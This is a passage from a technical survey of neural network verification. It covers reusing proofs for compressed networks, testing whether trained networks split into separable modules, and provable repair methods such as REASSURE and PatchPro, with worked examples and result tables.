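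A low disagreement rate does protect against an attacker in one case, randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. If a large enough majority of the copies get the same class, the answer provably stays the same when the input changes slightly, up to a small statistical risk. Suppose the original picks class A on at least 90% of the noisy copies, and a pruned version disagrees with it on at most 1% of them. The pruned version must then pick A on at least 89%, which may still be enough for a guarantee. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* reuses the original's guarantee this way and reports certifying modified networks up to 4.1 times faster than starting again. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for each input.

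### Reusing a proof for a compressed version

Another option is to prove the property separately for each version but reuse part of the earlier work. A verifier can store a template, which is a set of values at a middle layer from which the rest of the network provably reaches the right class. For a new version, it first checks that the template still works with the new later layers. If it does, the verifier can finish a query early whenever the outputs of the early layers fall inside the template. CoVeNN similarly uses a box between two parts of a network.

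In *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022) applied this idea to pruned and quantized networks. In the best case, their tool was 4.1 times as fast as the verifier DeepZ. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied templates shared between queries about the same network and found that these templates could slow verification down. Their tool, FastCert, chooses which layers should have templates and uses none if they are unlikely to help.

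On one digit-recognition network, Das and colleagues ran 750,000 queries, which took 5,293 seconds without templates. Ordinary templates settled 57.8% of the queries early and made verification 1.28 times as fast. FastCert's templates settled 85.2% early, but made verification only 1.41 times as fast as it was without templates.

The kind of compression also matters. *MUC-G4* (2025) stores combinations of neuron on/off states that the original network's proof ruled out, then checks whether they are still impossible in the compressed network. Most were still impossible after quantization. Pruning disturbed the neurons more, which slowed the search. *MUC-G4* acknowledges that its overall speed may be disappointing, largely because it used a basic solver.

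Reuse gives each version its own proof, so δ isn't needed. However, a verifier must first complete a proof for the original or for another network of about the same size. Reuse therefore saves time when there are many versions, but it doesn't help when the original is too hard to verify.

### Deploying the substitute

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to deploy the substitute, so that the proof applies to the network in use. Shriver and colleagues intended this. They suggest that a developer set limits on error and verification time, then look for a network that meets both. With limits of 0.01 and three hours, the lightly reduced DAVE-2 would qualify. Learning from a robust teacher can also speed up the training of a robust substitute. Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, report that it made such training eight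 times as fast on average, with comparable robustness.

Deploying the substitute may have drawbacks besides lower accuracy. Two networks can be equally accurate but confident about different inputs, as the example of the handwritten 3 suggests, so a system that sends uncertain cases to a person would send different ones. Evidence from the original's road tests or years of use also doesn't automatically apply to the substitute. This matters much less for a new product with no such history, and deploying the substitute is then a good solution if its accuracy is acceptable.

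Even then, rounding leaves a small version of the transfer problem. Tsao and Talbot (2026) point out in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that ordinary computer arithmetic can't represent even 0.1 exactly. The exact network that many verifiers reason about is therefore in effect a substitute for the deployed one, with a tiny δ. If an engineer can bound the rounding error in each score, a proven margin of more than twice that bound is enough for the result to hold for the deployed network.

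### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could test whether substitutes help to verify an original that must stay in use by comparing two approaches on the same networks and properties, with the same hardware and time limit. The first would verify each original directly with a current tool such as α,β-CROWN. The second would train substitutes of several sizes, verify them and bound δ, all within the time limit. The approaches would be compared by how many properties they proved for the originals.

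The test should include original networks that direct verification can't handle, since those are the ones people want substitutes for. If the second approach proved properties of those networks, it would be worth using. If it succeeded only where direct verification also did, and took longer, engineers would do better to verify the original directly or deploy the substitute. The same experiment could measure how much accuracy they would lose by deploying each substitute.

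## Whether trained networks contain separable parts

An engineer who can't verify a whole network could cut it into modules instead of training a substitute. This works only if each module can recognize its class without most of the rest of the network. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training produces such modules and about how to test for them.

Researchers who extract modules usually judge them by test accuracy. Pan and Rajan used this measure to conclude that decomposing convolutional networks reduces accuracy only slightly. Lee and colleagues reply that test accuracy can fail to reflect changes near the boundaries between classes. They also argue that separability depends on the trained network, not on the decomposition method, so some networks can't be separated properly by any method.

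### What test accuracy can miss

Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly. Its modules give a different answer on 20 images, correcting ten of the network's errors and adding ten new ones, so both are 95% accurate. If all 20 images are among the 200 on which the network was least certain, the modules disagree with it on 10% of those. Inputs on which the network is uncertain matter for verification because a small change to one can change the class the network assigns.

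Lee and colleagues therefore set three conditions, which they call a contract:

- **Disagreement:** An input's margin is the gap between its two highest class scores. On the 20% of inputs with the smallest margins, the modules together may choose a different class from the original at most 10% of the time.
- **Overlap:** For any two modules, the number of units (neurons or channels) they share, divided by the number that at least one of them uses, may be at most 0.5. If one module uses neurons 1 to 6 and another uses neurons 4 to 9, they share three of nine, so the overlap is 0.33.
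- **Size:** Each module must leave out at least 30% of the network.

The limits on overlap and size stop an engineer from passing by using the whole network as every module. The limit on disagreement is needed because any small, distinct pieces could otherwise pass, even if they classified badly.

### How SAVED cuts a network

Lee and colleagues' program, SAVED, looks for modules that meet the contract in four steps.

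1. It starts with one full copy of the network per class. Each copy outputs the score for its own class and the highest score among the others.
2. It creates inputs near the class boundaries. Starting from an ordinary input, it makes small changes until the predicted class changes. It then tests the midpoint between the two inputs and keeps the half in which the change occurs. Ten such halvings narrow the gap about a thousandfold.
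3. It trains a mask for each copy, which selects the units to keep. The weights themselves stay fixed. Training penalizes wrong answers, on ordinary and boundary inputs alike, and also penalizes large masks. The target is to remove half of the units.
4. It combines the modules and checks the contract.

Lee and colleagues tested SAVED on BERT-small, a small version of a 2018 language model. The two tasks were sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories (DBPedia-14) and news stories into four topics (AG News). They compared SAVED with Wanda, which prunes weights according to their size and the activity passing through them, and with a method that keeps the neurons most informative about the class.

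| Task | Method | Disagreement | Largest overlap | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14 | SAVED | 0.052 | 0.363 | Yes |
| DBPedia-14 | SAVED, with masks that initially favor large weights | 0.127 | 0.922 | No |
| DBPedia-14 | Wanda, removing single weights | 0.010 | 0.994 | No |
| DBPedia-14 | Wanda, removing whole neurons | 0.380 | 0.989 | No |
| DBPedia-14 | Keeping informative neurons | 0.349 | 0.867 | No |
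| AG News | SAVED | 0.213 | 0.395 | No |

The result for Wanda with single weights supports Lee and colleagues' main criticism. The modules almost always agreed with the original network, even on low-margin inputs, but all 14 were nearly the same network. Good predictions from modules are therefore not enough to show that a network has separate parts.

Two image classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-34 and the vision transformer DeiT-small, failed the test for separable modules on CIFAR-10. When the masks removed whole units, the modules were distinct but disagreed with the original network too often. Removing single weights reduced the disagreement, but the modules then overlapped almost completely. Lee and colleagues report only passes and failures for these networks, so it isn't clear how close they came to passing.

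### Problems with the contract and the evidence

Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers can largely be separated into parts, while vision models are harder to separate. But BERT passed on only one of two tasks, DBPedia-14, and whether a model passes depends on the chosen limits. BERT would have failed on both tasks with a disagreement limit of 5% instead of 10%, and passed on both with a limit of 25%.

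The inputs with the lowest 20% of margins also vary in difficulty between tasks. Text classifiers usually make far fewer mistakes on DBPedia-14 than on AG News, so even the lowest fifth of DBPedia-14 probably includes many easy entries. A fairer comparison would use inputs that are equally uncertain on both tasks. The contract doesn't cover the other 80% of inputs, so modules could change many answers there and still pass.

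Disagreement varied widely between classes, which the average doesn't show. On DBPedia-14 it was 0.017 for the best class and 0.507 for the worst. Lee and colleagues explain that other modules can make up for one module's errors when all of them run together, but that doesn't help an engineer who wants to prove something about the worst module by itself.

The low overlap is also weaker evidence of separable parts than it seems. Two modules that each keep a random half of the neurons share, on average, a quarter of all the neurons and together use three quarters, so their overlap is 0.33. The largest overlap on DBPedia-14 was 0.363. If 14 modules each keep half of the neurons, their average overlap can't be below 0.30, whichever neurons they keep. SAVED's modules may therefore be about as distinct as random halves. A network with many redundant neurons could produce such modules even if no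 neuron is specific to any class, because many different halves can do the same job.

The failures don't rule out separable parts either, because a better search might find them. On DBPedia-14, the same network passed or failed depending on how SAVED initialized the masks, so the cutting method is at least partly responsible for the results.

### Score margins and distance to the boundary

Lee and colleagues define the boundary region by how much an input must change before its class changes. This distance is hard to compute, so they use score margins instead. On DBPedia-14, they add 0.0115 to the measured disagreement to allow for chance, and state with 95% confidence that the true disagreement near the boundary is at most 0.0636.

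That allowance covers only the error from using a limited number of samples, not the error from treating a small margin as a small distance, as the proof does. Suppose one input is 0.01 from the boundary, where the scores change quickly, and has a margin of 1. Another is 1 away, where the scores change slowly, and has a margin of 0.1. A test based on margins would select the distant input and miss the close one, and collecting more samples wouldn't correct this.

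In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) measured how well margins track distance in 32 image classifiers trained to resist attacks. They estimated each distance with an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the class. The rank correlation between margin and distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.85, which means the two measures put between about 64% and just over 92% of image pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

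For the classifier with the lowest correlation, a margin cutoff that caught 95% of the images near a boundary also flagged 83% of the other images, while such a cutoff flagged 12% for one of the best classifiers. Margins can therefore be a good stand-in for distance, but researchers need to check this for each network, and Lee and colleagues don't report doing so.

### Parts in ordinary networks

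Other researchers have looked for parts without using Lee and colleagues' contract. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) tests whether neurons form groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. It compares each network with 320 copies whose weights have been shuffled. Every network trained on pictures of clothing was more clearly grouped than all of its copies, but only one of the ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 was, and five were less clearly grouped than all of their copies.

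Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, measured grouping as the sum of squared weights inside groups divided by the sum of all squared weights. If two neurons each have one connection of weight 3 within their own group and one of weight 1 to the other group, the measure is 18/20, or 0.9. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 0.6 when they divided it into two groups, slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance.

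Strong connections don't show what a group does, though. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for function directly by training masks over individual weights. For each CIFAR-10 class in turn, they trained a mask on the other nine classes so that it kept only the weights those nine needed. They did this in a simple convolutional network and in ResNet-110. Accuracy on the excluded class fell sharply, while accuracy on the others barely changed. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network tended to misclassify airplanes as birds or ships.

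This result and Lee and colleagues' results for image classifiers can both be right, though they seem to conflict. A class may depend on a few weights of its own while sharing most of the network with other classes. Removing those few weights would harm performance only on that class, but a module containing all the weights needed to recognize the class would overlap heavily with the modules for other classes.

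Csordás and colleagues also found that the layout of inputs and outputs affected weight sharing more than the similarity of the tasks did. When they trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers, the networks learned addition twice, using mostly different weights. All the classes in an image classifier use the same pixels, which may be one reason they share so many weights. Csordás and colleagues warn that nobody knows how much sharing to expect or want, so any fixed limit on overlap is somewhat arbitrary.

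### Parts that don't line up with neurons

Masks can find only parts made of whole neurons, channels or weights. Suppose two neurons have the values u = a + b and v = a − b, where a matters for one task and b for another. Deleting either neuron damages both tasks. But u + v = 2a and u − v = 2b, so the two tasks are separable after a change of coordinates.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for separable parts in networks trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. They chose two tasks and tested whether removing one part harmed only the first task while removing another harmed only the second. A score of 0 means no such selective effect. In networks that used the smooth activation function tanh, parts made of whole neurons scored 0.00, parts found after rotating the coordinates scored 0.37, and parts found after a more flexible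 change of coordinates scored 0.47. In networks that used softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, parts made of whole neurons scored 0.59 without any change of coordinates.

Saha and colleagues also separated content from style in image classifiers. They tested the separation by checking which images looked similar within each part, rather than by removing the parts. Content and style are also different from classes such as "cat" and "dog", so the finding doesn't overturn Lee and colleagues' results. But it suggests that SAVED could miss some structure by masking whole units.

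Such parts would probably be less useful to a verifier. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, and max(0, a + b) doesn't generally equal max(0, a) + max(0, b). If a is 1 and b is −1, the first is 0 and the second is 1. So a verifier might still have to analyze both neurons to prove something about a alone, and the number of undecided ReLUs might not fall.

### Training networks to come apart

Engineers can also encourage separable parts during training. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) reports doing this in simple networks with little loss of accuracy. Golechha and colleagues divided layers into arbitrary groups of equal size and added a training reward for keeping large weights within the groups. When they used four groups on CIFAR-10, the groups specialized in particular classes. One group could recognize deer by itself, and the network could no longer recognize deer without that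 group. The set of connections needed for each class was 61% larger on average in networks trained without the reward.

They argue that such grouping also greatly reduces the number of linear pieces in a ReLU network. But the states of independent groups can occur in any combination, so a verifier saves work only if it can check the property on each group separately.

MODA, which trains networks to use different neurons for different classes, gives the clearest figures on overlap. *Modularizing while Training* also aims for low overlap between modules, which it calls low coupling. Ngo and colleagues divide the shared weights by the size of the whole network, so small modules look more distinct than they do under Lee and colleagues' measure. The figures in the last column below are approximate because they are converted from Ngo and colleagues' averages for VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

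| Method | Average module size | Shared weights as a percentage of the whole network | Overlap by Lee and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODA | 2.7% | 1.4% | 0.35 |
| *Modularizing while Training* | 52.2% | 50.5% | 0.94 |
| GradSplitter | 58.7% | 55.3% | 0.89 |
| INCITE | 52.0% | 51.0% | 0.96 |

MODA's overlap is similar to SAVED's on DBPedia-14, but MODA's modules are so small that random modules of the same size would overlap by only about 0.01. They overlap far more than that because they use the same early layers. In the last three convolutional layers, pairs of modules share less than 0.15% of the weights. The modules therefore seem to really specialize, building on shared early processing. Ngo and colleagues measured accuracy but not disagreement near class boundaries, so MODA's modules might still fail that part of the contract.

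### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models already contain separate components. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. If each expert handled one subject, an engineer could study or remove the experts for one subject separately from the rest.

Researchers disagree about how specialized these experts are. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that neurons inside experts respond to fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in ordinary layers, so people can treat a whole expert as an interpretable module. *RouterInterp* (2026) describes each expert as handling many small, scattered topics. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) concludes that researchers shouldn't expect routing to match human categories unless training explicitly encourages it.

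*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) tested whether training could make a network's parts separable. It compared two models, each with 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, trained on the same trillion tokens. In the standard model, each token could use any expert. In the EMO model, all the tokens in a document had to use experts from the same limited pool, which could differ between documents. Documents usually stick to one subject, so this encouraged the experts for each subject to form a group.

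They then kept only the experts most relevant to a subject and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With a quarter of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the standard model about 10. With an eighth, they lost about 3 and 15 points. Both full models scored around 42%, and guessing gives 25%, so with an eighth of its experts the standard model lost most of its advantage over guessing. The full EMO model did slightly worse than the full standard model on four of five sets of tests, by up to 1.9 points.

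This is better evidence than Lee and colleagues' own experiments that separability depends on the network. The two models had the same architecture and training data, and Wang and colleagues selected experts from both in the same ways, so the difference came from the training method. Architecture alone therefore doesn't determine whether a network is separable. However, EMO's parts correspond to broad subjects, and even an eighth of its experts have more than a billion parameters, far more than current verifiers can handle.

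### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could train image and text classifiers with the same number of classes, some in the ordinary way and some to be modular. They could split each network into modules with several methods, including random masks of the same size. For each method, they would measure disagreement at several fixed levels of certainty and plot it against overlap and module size, instead of reporting a single pass or failure. They would also estimate distances to the decision boundary on a sample of inputs to check whether margins track these distances.

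One test would be to remove the units specific to each module and measure how much accuracy each class loses. If an ordinary network has separable parts, learned masks should perform much better than random ones, repeated searches should find similar modules, and removing one module's own units should mainly reduce accuracy on its own class. If the network is merely redundant, different searches should find different modules that work about equally well, and removing one module's own units should have little effect on any class. For ReLU networks small enough to verify, running the same verifier on the modules and on the original network would show whether verifying the modules takes less computation.

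## Whether repairing one part leaves the rest unchanged

If a network had fully separate parts, an engineer could repair one without affecting the others. Most trained networks share neurons between tasks, so a repair either changes weights that affect many inputs or adds something that acts only on the inputs the network handles wrongly. The repaired network should provably satisfy the property it violated and behave as before on all other inputs. Cohen and Stricman's solver could achieve this only for tiny networks, and replacing a class module often lowered accuracy.

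Limiting side effects also matters in practice because, as Wurm notes, a repair must be small enough for the rest of the safety case to remain valid. If a repair can change the output anywhere, engineers have to redo every earlier proof about the network.

### Changing a weight that many inputs share

Here is a network with one input x between 0 and 3:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

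The network's output rises from 0 to 1, stays at 1 while x is between 1 and 2, and then rises to 2. Suppose the required property is that the output is at most 0.8 for every x between 1 and 2. The network violates this property throughout that range.

An engineer could lower the first neuron's outgoing weight from 1 to 0.8. This subtracts 0.2x from the output, which is enough to satisfy the property. But the neuron is on for every positive input, so the change also affects inputs where nothing was wrong. At x = 3, for example, the output falls from 2 to 1.4.

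Many repair methods look for the smallest change to the weights in order to minimize side effects. In *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out that a small change to the weights doesn't guarantee minimal side effects. Their method changes one layer while keeping the outputs as close as possible to the correct answers in the training data, which is a better measure of side effects. However, it imposes the required property only at sampled inputs, so violations could remain between them.

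### Turning repair into a linear program

Another way to repair f is to change its second neuron from ReLU(x − 1) to ReLU(x − 0.8). This lowers the flat part to 0.8, but it also makes the neuron switch on at x = 0.8 instead of x = 1. In a deep network, changing where one neuron switches can also change where later neurons switch, so the output depends on the weights in a complicated way.

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this problem in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* by keeping two copies of the network. The first copy never changes and only determines which neurons are on. The second copy uses those on/off states to compute the output. If an engineer changes one layer of the second copy, the output at any given input is a linear function of the changes.

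In the example, suppose the second neuron contributes (1 + s)x − 1 + c when it is on, instead of x − 1. For x between 1 and 2, the output is then

1 − sx − c.

This is a straight line, so it stays at or below 0.8 if both of its ends do. The property therefore becomes two linear constraints, s + c ≥ 0.2 and 2s + c ≥ 0.2. A linear program finds the smallest changes that satisfy them, such as s = 0 and c = 0.2. If the linear program has no solution, changing this layer alone can't repair the network.

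The repair still has side effects. The second neuron is on for every x above 1, so the output is also 0.2 lower between 2 and 3. Because the switching points stay fixed while the values change, the output now jumps from 1 to 0.8 at x = 1. In one of Sotoudeh and Thakur's examples, the repaired network's output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47 at a point where the original's output was −1.

The tests covered three tasks. The first used photographs that often mislead image classifiers. The second used lines between clear and foggy images of the same digit, so each line covers every amount of fog in between. The third used two-dimensional slices of an ACAS Xu network's input space. In each row below, the method repaired everything it was given.

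| Network | Parameters | Repaired inputs | Accuracy lost elsewhere | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, photographs | 727,626 | 752 images | 5.3 points | 8 min 28 s |
| Digit classifier, second layer | 88,010 | 100 lines | 2.4 points | 10 min 56 s |
| Digit classifier, third layer | 88,010 | 100 lines | 5.9 points | 18 s |
| ACAS Xu | 13,350 | 10 slices | None | 21 s |

On the photographs, ordinary retraining on the faulty images lost 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on the settings, and took more than an hour. But the linear program's figures come from the best of ten layers, chosen using the same test images that measured the loss. Trying all ten layers one after another took over four hours.

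With the better of two settings, retraining gained 60 points on foggy digits outside the repair set, compared with 43 to 46 for the linear program. It took 1.6 seconds and lost 3.2 points on clear digits. With the other setting, it lost 31.4 points on clear digits, and neither setting gives a proof for the lines.

The repaired network stores only one extra copy of the changed layer. The layers after it run twice, once to determine the on/off states and once to compute the output.

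### Why the proof covered only slices

To repair a whole region, the program must list every linear piece of the network inside it and impose the property at each of its corners. In *SyReNN*, Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur describe a tool that finds these pieces exactly. It goes around the edge of a flat polygon and cuts the polygon wherever a neuron switches. This is fast in practice for one- and two-dimensional sets, but can take exponential time in the worst case.

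For a network with m neurons and n input dimensions, the expected number of pieces is on the order of mⁿ. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, which gives about 90,000 pieces in two dimensions and 2.4 trillion in five. This is why Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten slices instead of the full five-dimensional input set.

The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 other counterexamples to the same property. That is a large share for a repair using ten slices, but the network still broke the property on the remaining 290. The proof covers only the slices, so engineers would need a separate proof for the inputs between them.

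### Adding a patch that fades at its border

An engineer can also leave f unchanged and add a second small network, or patch, to its output. The patch should output −0.2 for x between 1 and 2, and zero almost everywhere else. A ReLU network's output can't jump, so the patch has to fade to zero over a strip on each side. With strips of width d, four neurons are enough:

p(x) = −(0.2/d) × [ReLU(x − 1 + d) − ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 2 − d)]

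The table compares the patch, with d = 0.1, with the repair that lowered the first neuron's weight.

| x | Original | With the patch | With the lower weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2.05 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |

Any earlier proof about inputs below 0.9 or above 2.1 still holds for the patched network. But the strips can cause new faults. The original network satisfies the property "changing x by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.02", because its slope is never more than 1. The patched network has a slope of 3 between 2 and 2.1, so it breaks this property. Widening the strips to 0.2 would reduce the slope to 2, which is just low enough, but the patch would then affect more inputs that the original network handled correctly.

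REASSURE, which Fu and Li introduced in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), builds such patches for ReLU networks with many inputs. For each linear region that contains a faulty input, it finds a linear correction and adds a patch that applies the correction there. Under the locality guarantee, the patch affects other regions only within a border that an engineer can make as narrow as desired. Under the minimality guarantee, no other repair that is linear on the region has a smaller maximum effect on the output. Neither guarantee limits how steep the output becomes at the border.

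Steep borders can make a network less robust. *REGLO* repairs networks that aren't robust across a whole input region. It relies on a proof that any counterexample must involve a large gradient, so it searches the steep linear regions for faults and corrects them by convex optimization. A badly designed patch could create more of these steep regions.

### Repairing one box at a time

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, divide the inputs into boxes, so they don't have to list linear regions. Their program works as follows:

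1. It halves any box on which the verifier DeepPoly can't prove the property, until it can't divide the box further.
2. In each box that still fails, it finds a counterexample and the neuron that contributes most to it.
3. It replaces that neuron's output with a constant that reduces the violation, then verifies the box again. It may repeat this for up to 5% of the neurons.
4. It adds a selector, which runs the edited copy for inputs in that box. Inputs outside the faulty boxes still go to the original network.

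They attempted 36 repairs of ACAS Xu networks. Of these, 34 were for violations of "property 2", which requires that "clear of conflict" not have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone. Each network had between 2 and 22 faulty boxes. Repairing a network took about six minutes on average and changed about three neurons per box.

The program succeeded on an average of 98.46% of boxes, but a property holds only if every box satisfies it. It fully repaired 32 of the 36 networks and left at least one box unrepaired in each of the other four. Dong and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when an input falls in an unrepaired box. They also sampled inputs from the property's input set on which the original network had satisfied the property, and the repaired networks agreed with the original on 97.51% of them.

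Dong and colleagues say that the repaired networks are 2 to 20 times larger than the originals because they store a full copy of the network for each faulty box. This seems avoidable, since a box with five inputs takes ten numbers to describe and its copy differs from the original in only about three neurons. All the repairs for a network with 22 faulty boxes would therefore fit in a few hundred numbers, compared with about 13,000 parameters in the network itself.

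A further test on image classifiers shows that the selector is essential. Dong and colleagues repaired the neighborhoods of individual images, then tested the edited copies on all images. A digit classifier with three hidden layers kept 98.7% of its original accuracy, but one with seven kept only 65.5%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the corresponding figures were 85.0% and 60.4%. The repairs to the seven-layer networks changed only about 11 to 14 of their 700 neurons, so changing few neurons doesn't keep a repair local, especially in deeper networks.

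### One patch for a whole property

*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents PatchPro, a tool that trains a patch for each box. The tool adds the patch's output to the original network's only when the input lies in that box. Training continues until DeepPoly's bounds rule out every wrong class, which proves the property. If the bounds stay too loose, PatchPro splits the box and continues training the same patch.

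One experiment compared several tools on 35 ACAS Xu networks that break property 2. Each tool received 500 counterexamples, or the property itself if the tool could use it. ART, an older method, retrains the original network's weights using a verifier's bounds.

| Method | Given counterexamples fixed | Other counterexamples fixed | Decisions changed on a separate test set | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
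| PatchPro | 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 21.4 s |
| ART | 100% | 100% | 5.2% | 16.8 s |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | 100% | 97.3% | 88.8% | 4.2 s |
| REASSURE | 100% | 92.2% | 85.1% | 540.9 s |

PatchPro used one patch per network. The patch was as large as the network itself, so the repair doubled the number of parameters.

REASSURE's 85.1% is hard to reconcile with its locality guarantee. If the test inputs lie outside the property's input set, PatchPro's patch is off there, which would explain its zero, but REASSURE's patches should be almost entirely off there too. REASSURE lost no accuracy in Chi and colleagues' tests on digit classifiers, as its guarantee implies. The ACAS Xu result may therefore come from a problem with the software or with how they ran it.

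The 88.8% for Sotoudeh and Thakur's method also contrasts with the result of their own ACAS Xu test, which found no side effects. That test concerned a different property and repaired slices instead of separate points. Its test points also seem to have come from the same part of the input space as the repairs, so it would have missed changes farther away.

### Repairs that fix only the listed inputs

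A repair can correct a network's output on every listed input and still leave it wrong on similar inputs. Chi and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier, using 100 images that an attacker could make it misclassify by changing each pixel by up to 0.1. APRNN, a successor to Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, preserves the original network's architecture.

| Method | Given attacks fixed | New attacks on the same images fixed | Images that withstood a stronger attack | Accuracy lost | Time |
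|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchPro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0 points | 32 s |
| APRNN | 100% | 46.3% | 0% | 25.8 points | 23 s |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | 100% | 47.5% | 0% | 5.6 points | 174 s |
| REASSURE | 100% | 3.2% | 0% | 0.0 points | 3,337 s |

REASSURE was the most local of the three older methods and generalized the least, probably because each patch covers one linear region and the neighborhood of an image can contain an enormous number of such regions. The older methods also had an easier task than PatchPro, since they repaired single points instead of whole boxes. They couldn't realistically repair boxes, because the number of corners in a box doubles with each pixel.

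PatchPro's perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because a simple rule could match them. Every input in a box should get the same class, so the rule would only have to check whether an input lies in a box and, if so, return that box's class. This would repair every box, leave all other inputs unchanged and need no verifier.

A rule could repair the ACAS Xu networks too. If the intruder is distant and slow and "clear of conflict" has the worst score, the rule would improve that score until it is no longer the worst. Engineers can enforce any property about a known set of inputs by checking each output and replacing the forbidden ones. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Chi and colleagues compared their methods with such a rule. A more elaborate repair is worthwhile only if it also corrects similar faults that nobody listed, or if its outputs are more sensible than the rule's.

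Chi and colleagues report that PatchPro also protects images outside the repaired boxes. For a new image, it switches on every patch whose central image has the same predicted class. On the digit classifier above, 97.2% of test images then withstood attack. However, PatchPro uses the unattacked image to choose the patches and keeps them on during the attack. A deployed system would usually receive only the attacked image, which the original network might already misclassify, so it could switch on the wrong patches. Chi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a separate detector for attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the share of images that withstood attack equaled each network's ordinary accuracy, 93.4% for one and 88.3% for the other, so the patches may mostly be reinforcing the class the network gave to the unattacked image.

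### What happens as faults accumulate

Methods that edit shared weights tend to reduce accuracy more as they repair more faults. When Chi and colleagues used APRNN on VGG19, a large CIFAR-10 classifier with 93.4% accuracy, repairing 50 attacked images lowered accuracy by 24.0 points. Repairing 1,000 lowered it by 82.1 points, which left the network barely better than guessing among ten classes. The loss also depends on the network. The same number of repairs lowered ResNet18's accuracy by 19.5 points, and a small convolutional digit classifier lost less than half a point in one of the tests.

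Patches avoid this damage but take more time and space. On the digit classifier, REASSURE took 1,612 seconds for 50 faults, 3,337 for 100 and 6,801 for 200. That is about 33 seconds per fault, too slow to finish 500 within the 10,000-second limit. PatchPro repaired 1,000 images in 736 seconds, but each of its patches for digit images has about 7,850 parameters. A thousand patches therefore add about 7.9 million parameters, compared with 88,010 in the whole digit classifier that Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired. Sharing one patch among all the faults would save space, but when Chi and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, it fixed only 8% to 18% of the attacked images.

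Patches can also interfere with each other. If two boxes overlap, PatchPro adds both patches to the output of any input in the overlap. It trains each patch with the original network alone, so its proof doesn't cover both patches applied together. A similar problem arises at REASSURE's borders when neighboring regions both need patches.

For large networks, PatchPro does not provide a proof. It adds patches near the end of the network, where there are fewer values to track, and estimates which values can occur there by sampling attacks. Chi and colleagues used this version to repair ResNet152, a 152-layer classifier, on 1,000 images in 73 to 78 minutes. A strong attack then failed on all of the images, which is useful evidence, but a different attack could still succeed.

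A proven repair can still fail when its weights are rounded for storage. Wurm notes that repair tools usually search over continuous weights and then round them. Optimizers often stop exactly at the limit a property allows, which leaves no room for rounding. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's example with the large jump, one weight must change by 1.1333... to raise an output to its lower limit of −0.2. Rounding the change to 1.13 gives −0.205, which breaks the property. Engineers can guard against this by requiring a small margin or by verifying the rounded network.

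Newer work is still trying to solve these problems. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (2025) lists missing guarantees, limited scalability and high overhead among the weaknesses of existing methods, and proposes a single framework for repairing both safety violations and vulnerabilities to attack. Ma and colleagues use interval bounds for fairness repairs, which avoids having to list linear regions.

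These difficulties matter less when faults are few and lie in known regions, as in ACAS Xu. Dong and colleagues needed at most 22 boxes per network, and PatchPro needed one patch. Image classifiers are much harder to repair locally, because an attacker can find faults near almost any image. Repairing the neighborhoods around a thousand images leaves most other neighborhoods as vulnerable as before, unless the repairs generalize.

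### What a fair test would measure

Researchers could test whether local repair scales by collecting many faults in one network and holding out half of them. They would repair 10, 100 and then 1,000 of the rest with each method, and also with a simple rule that replaces forbidden outputs. After each round, an independent verifier would check the complete system, including its selector, borders and rounded weights.

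Researchers comparing repair methods would measure changed decisions separately inside the repaired regions, just outside them and far away, because an average over all inputs can hide damage at the borders. They would also record how many hidden faults each method fixed, the size it added and its running time.

A method that fixed many hidden faults without changing distant decisions would clearly be better than the rule. If it fixed only the listed faults, engineers would do better to use the rule when the faults are few and retrain the network when they are common.
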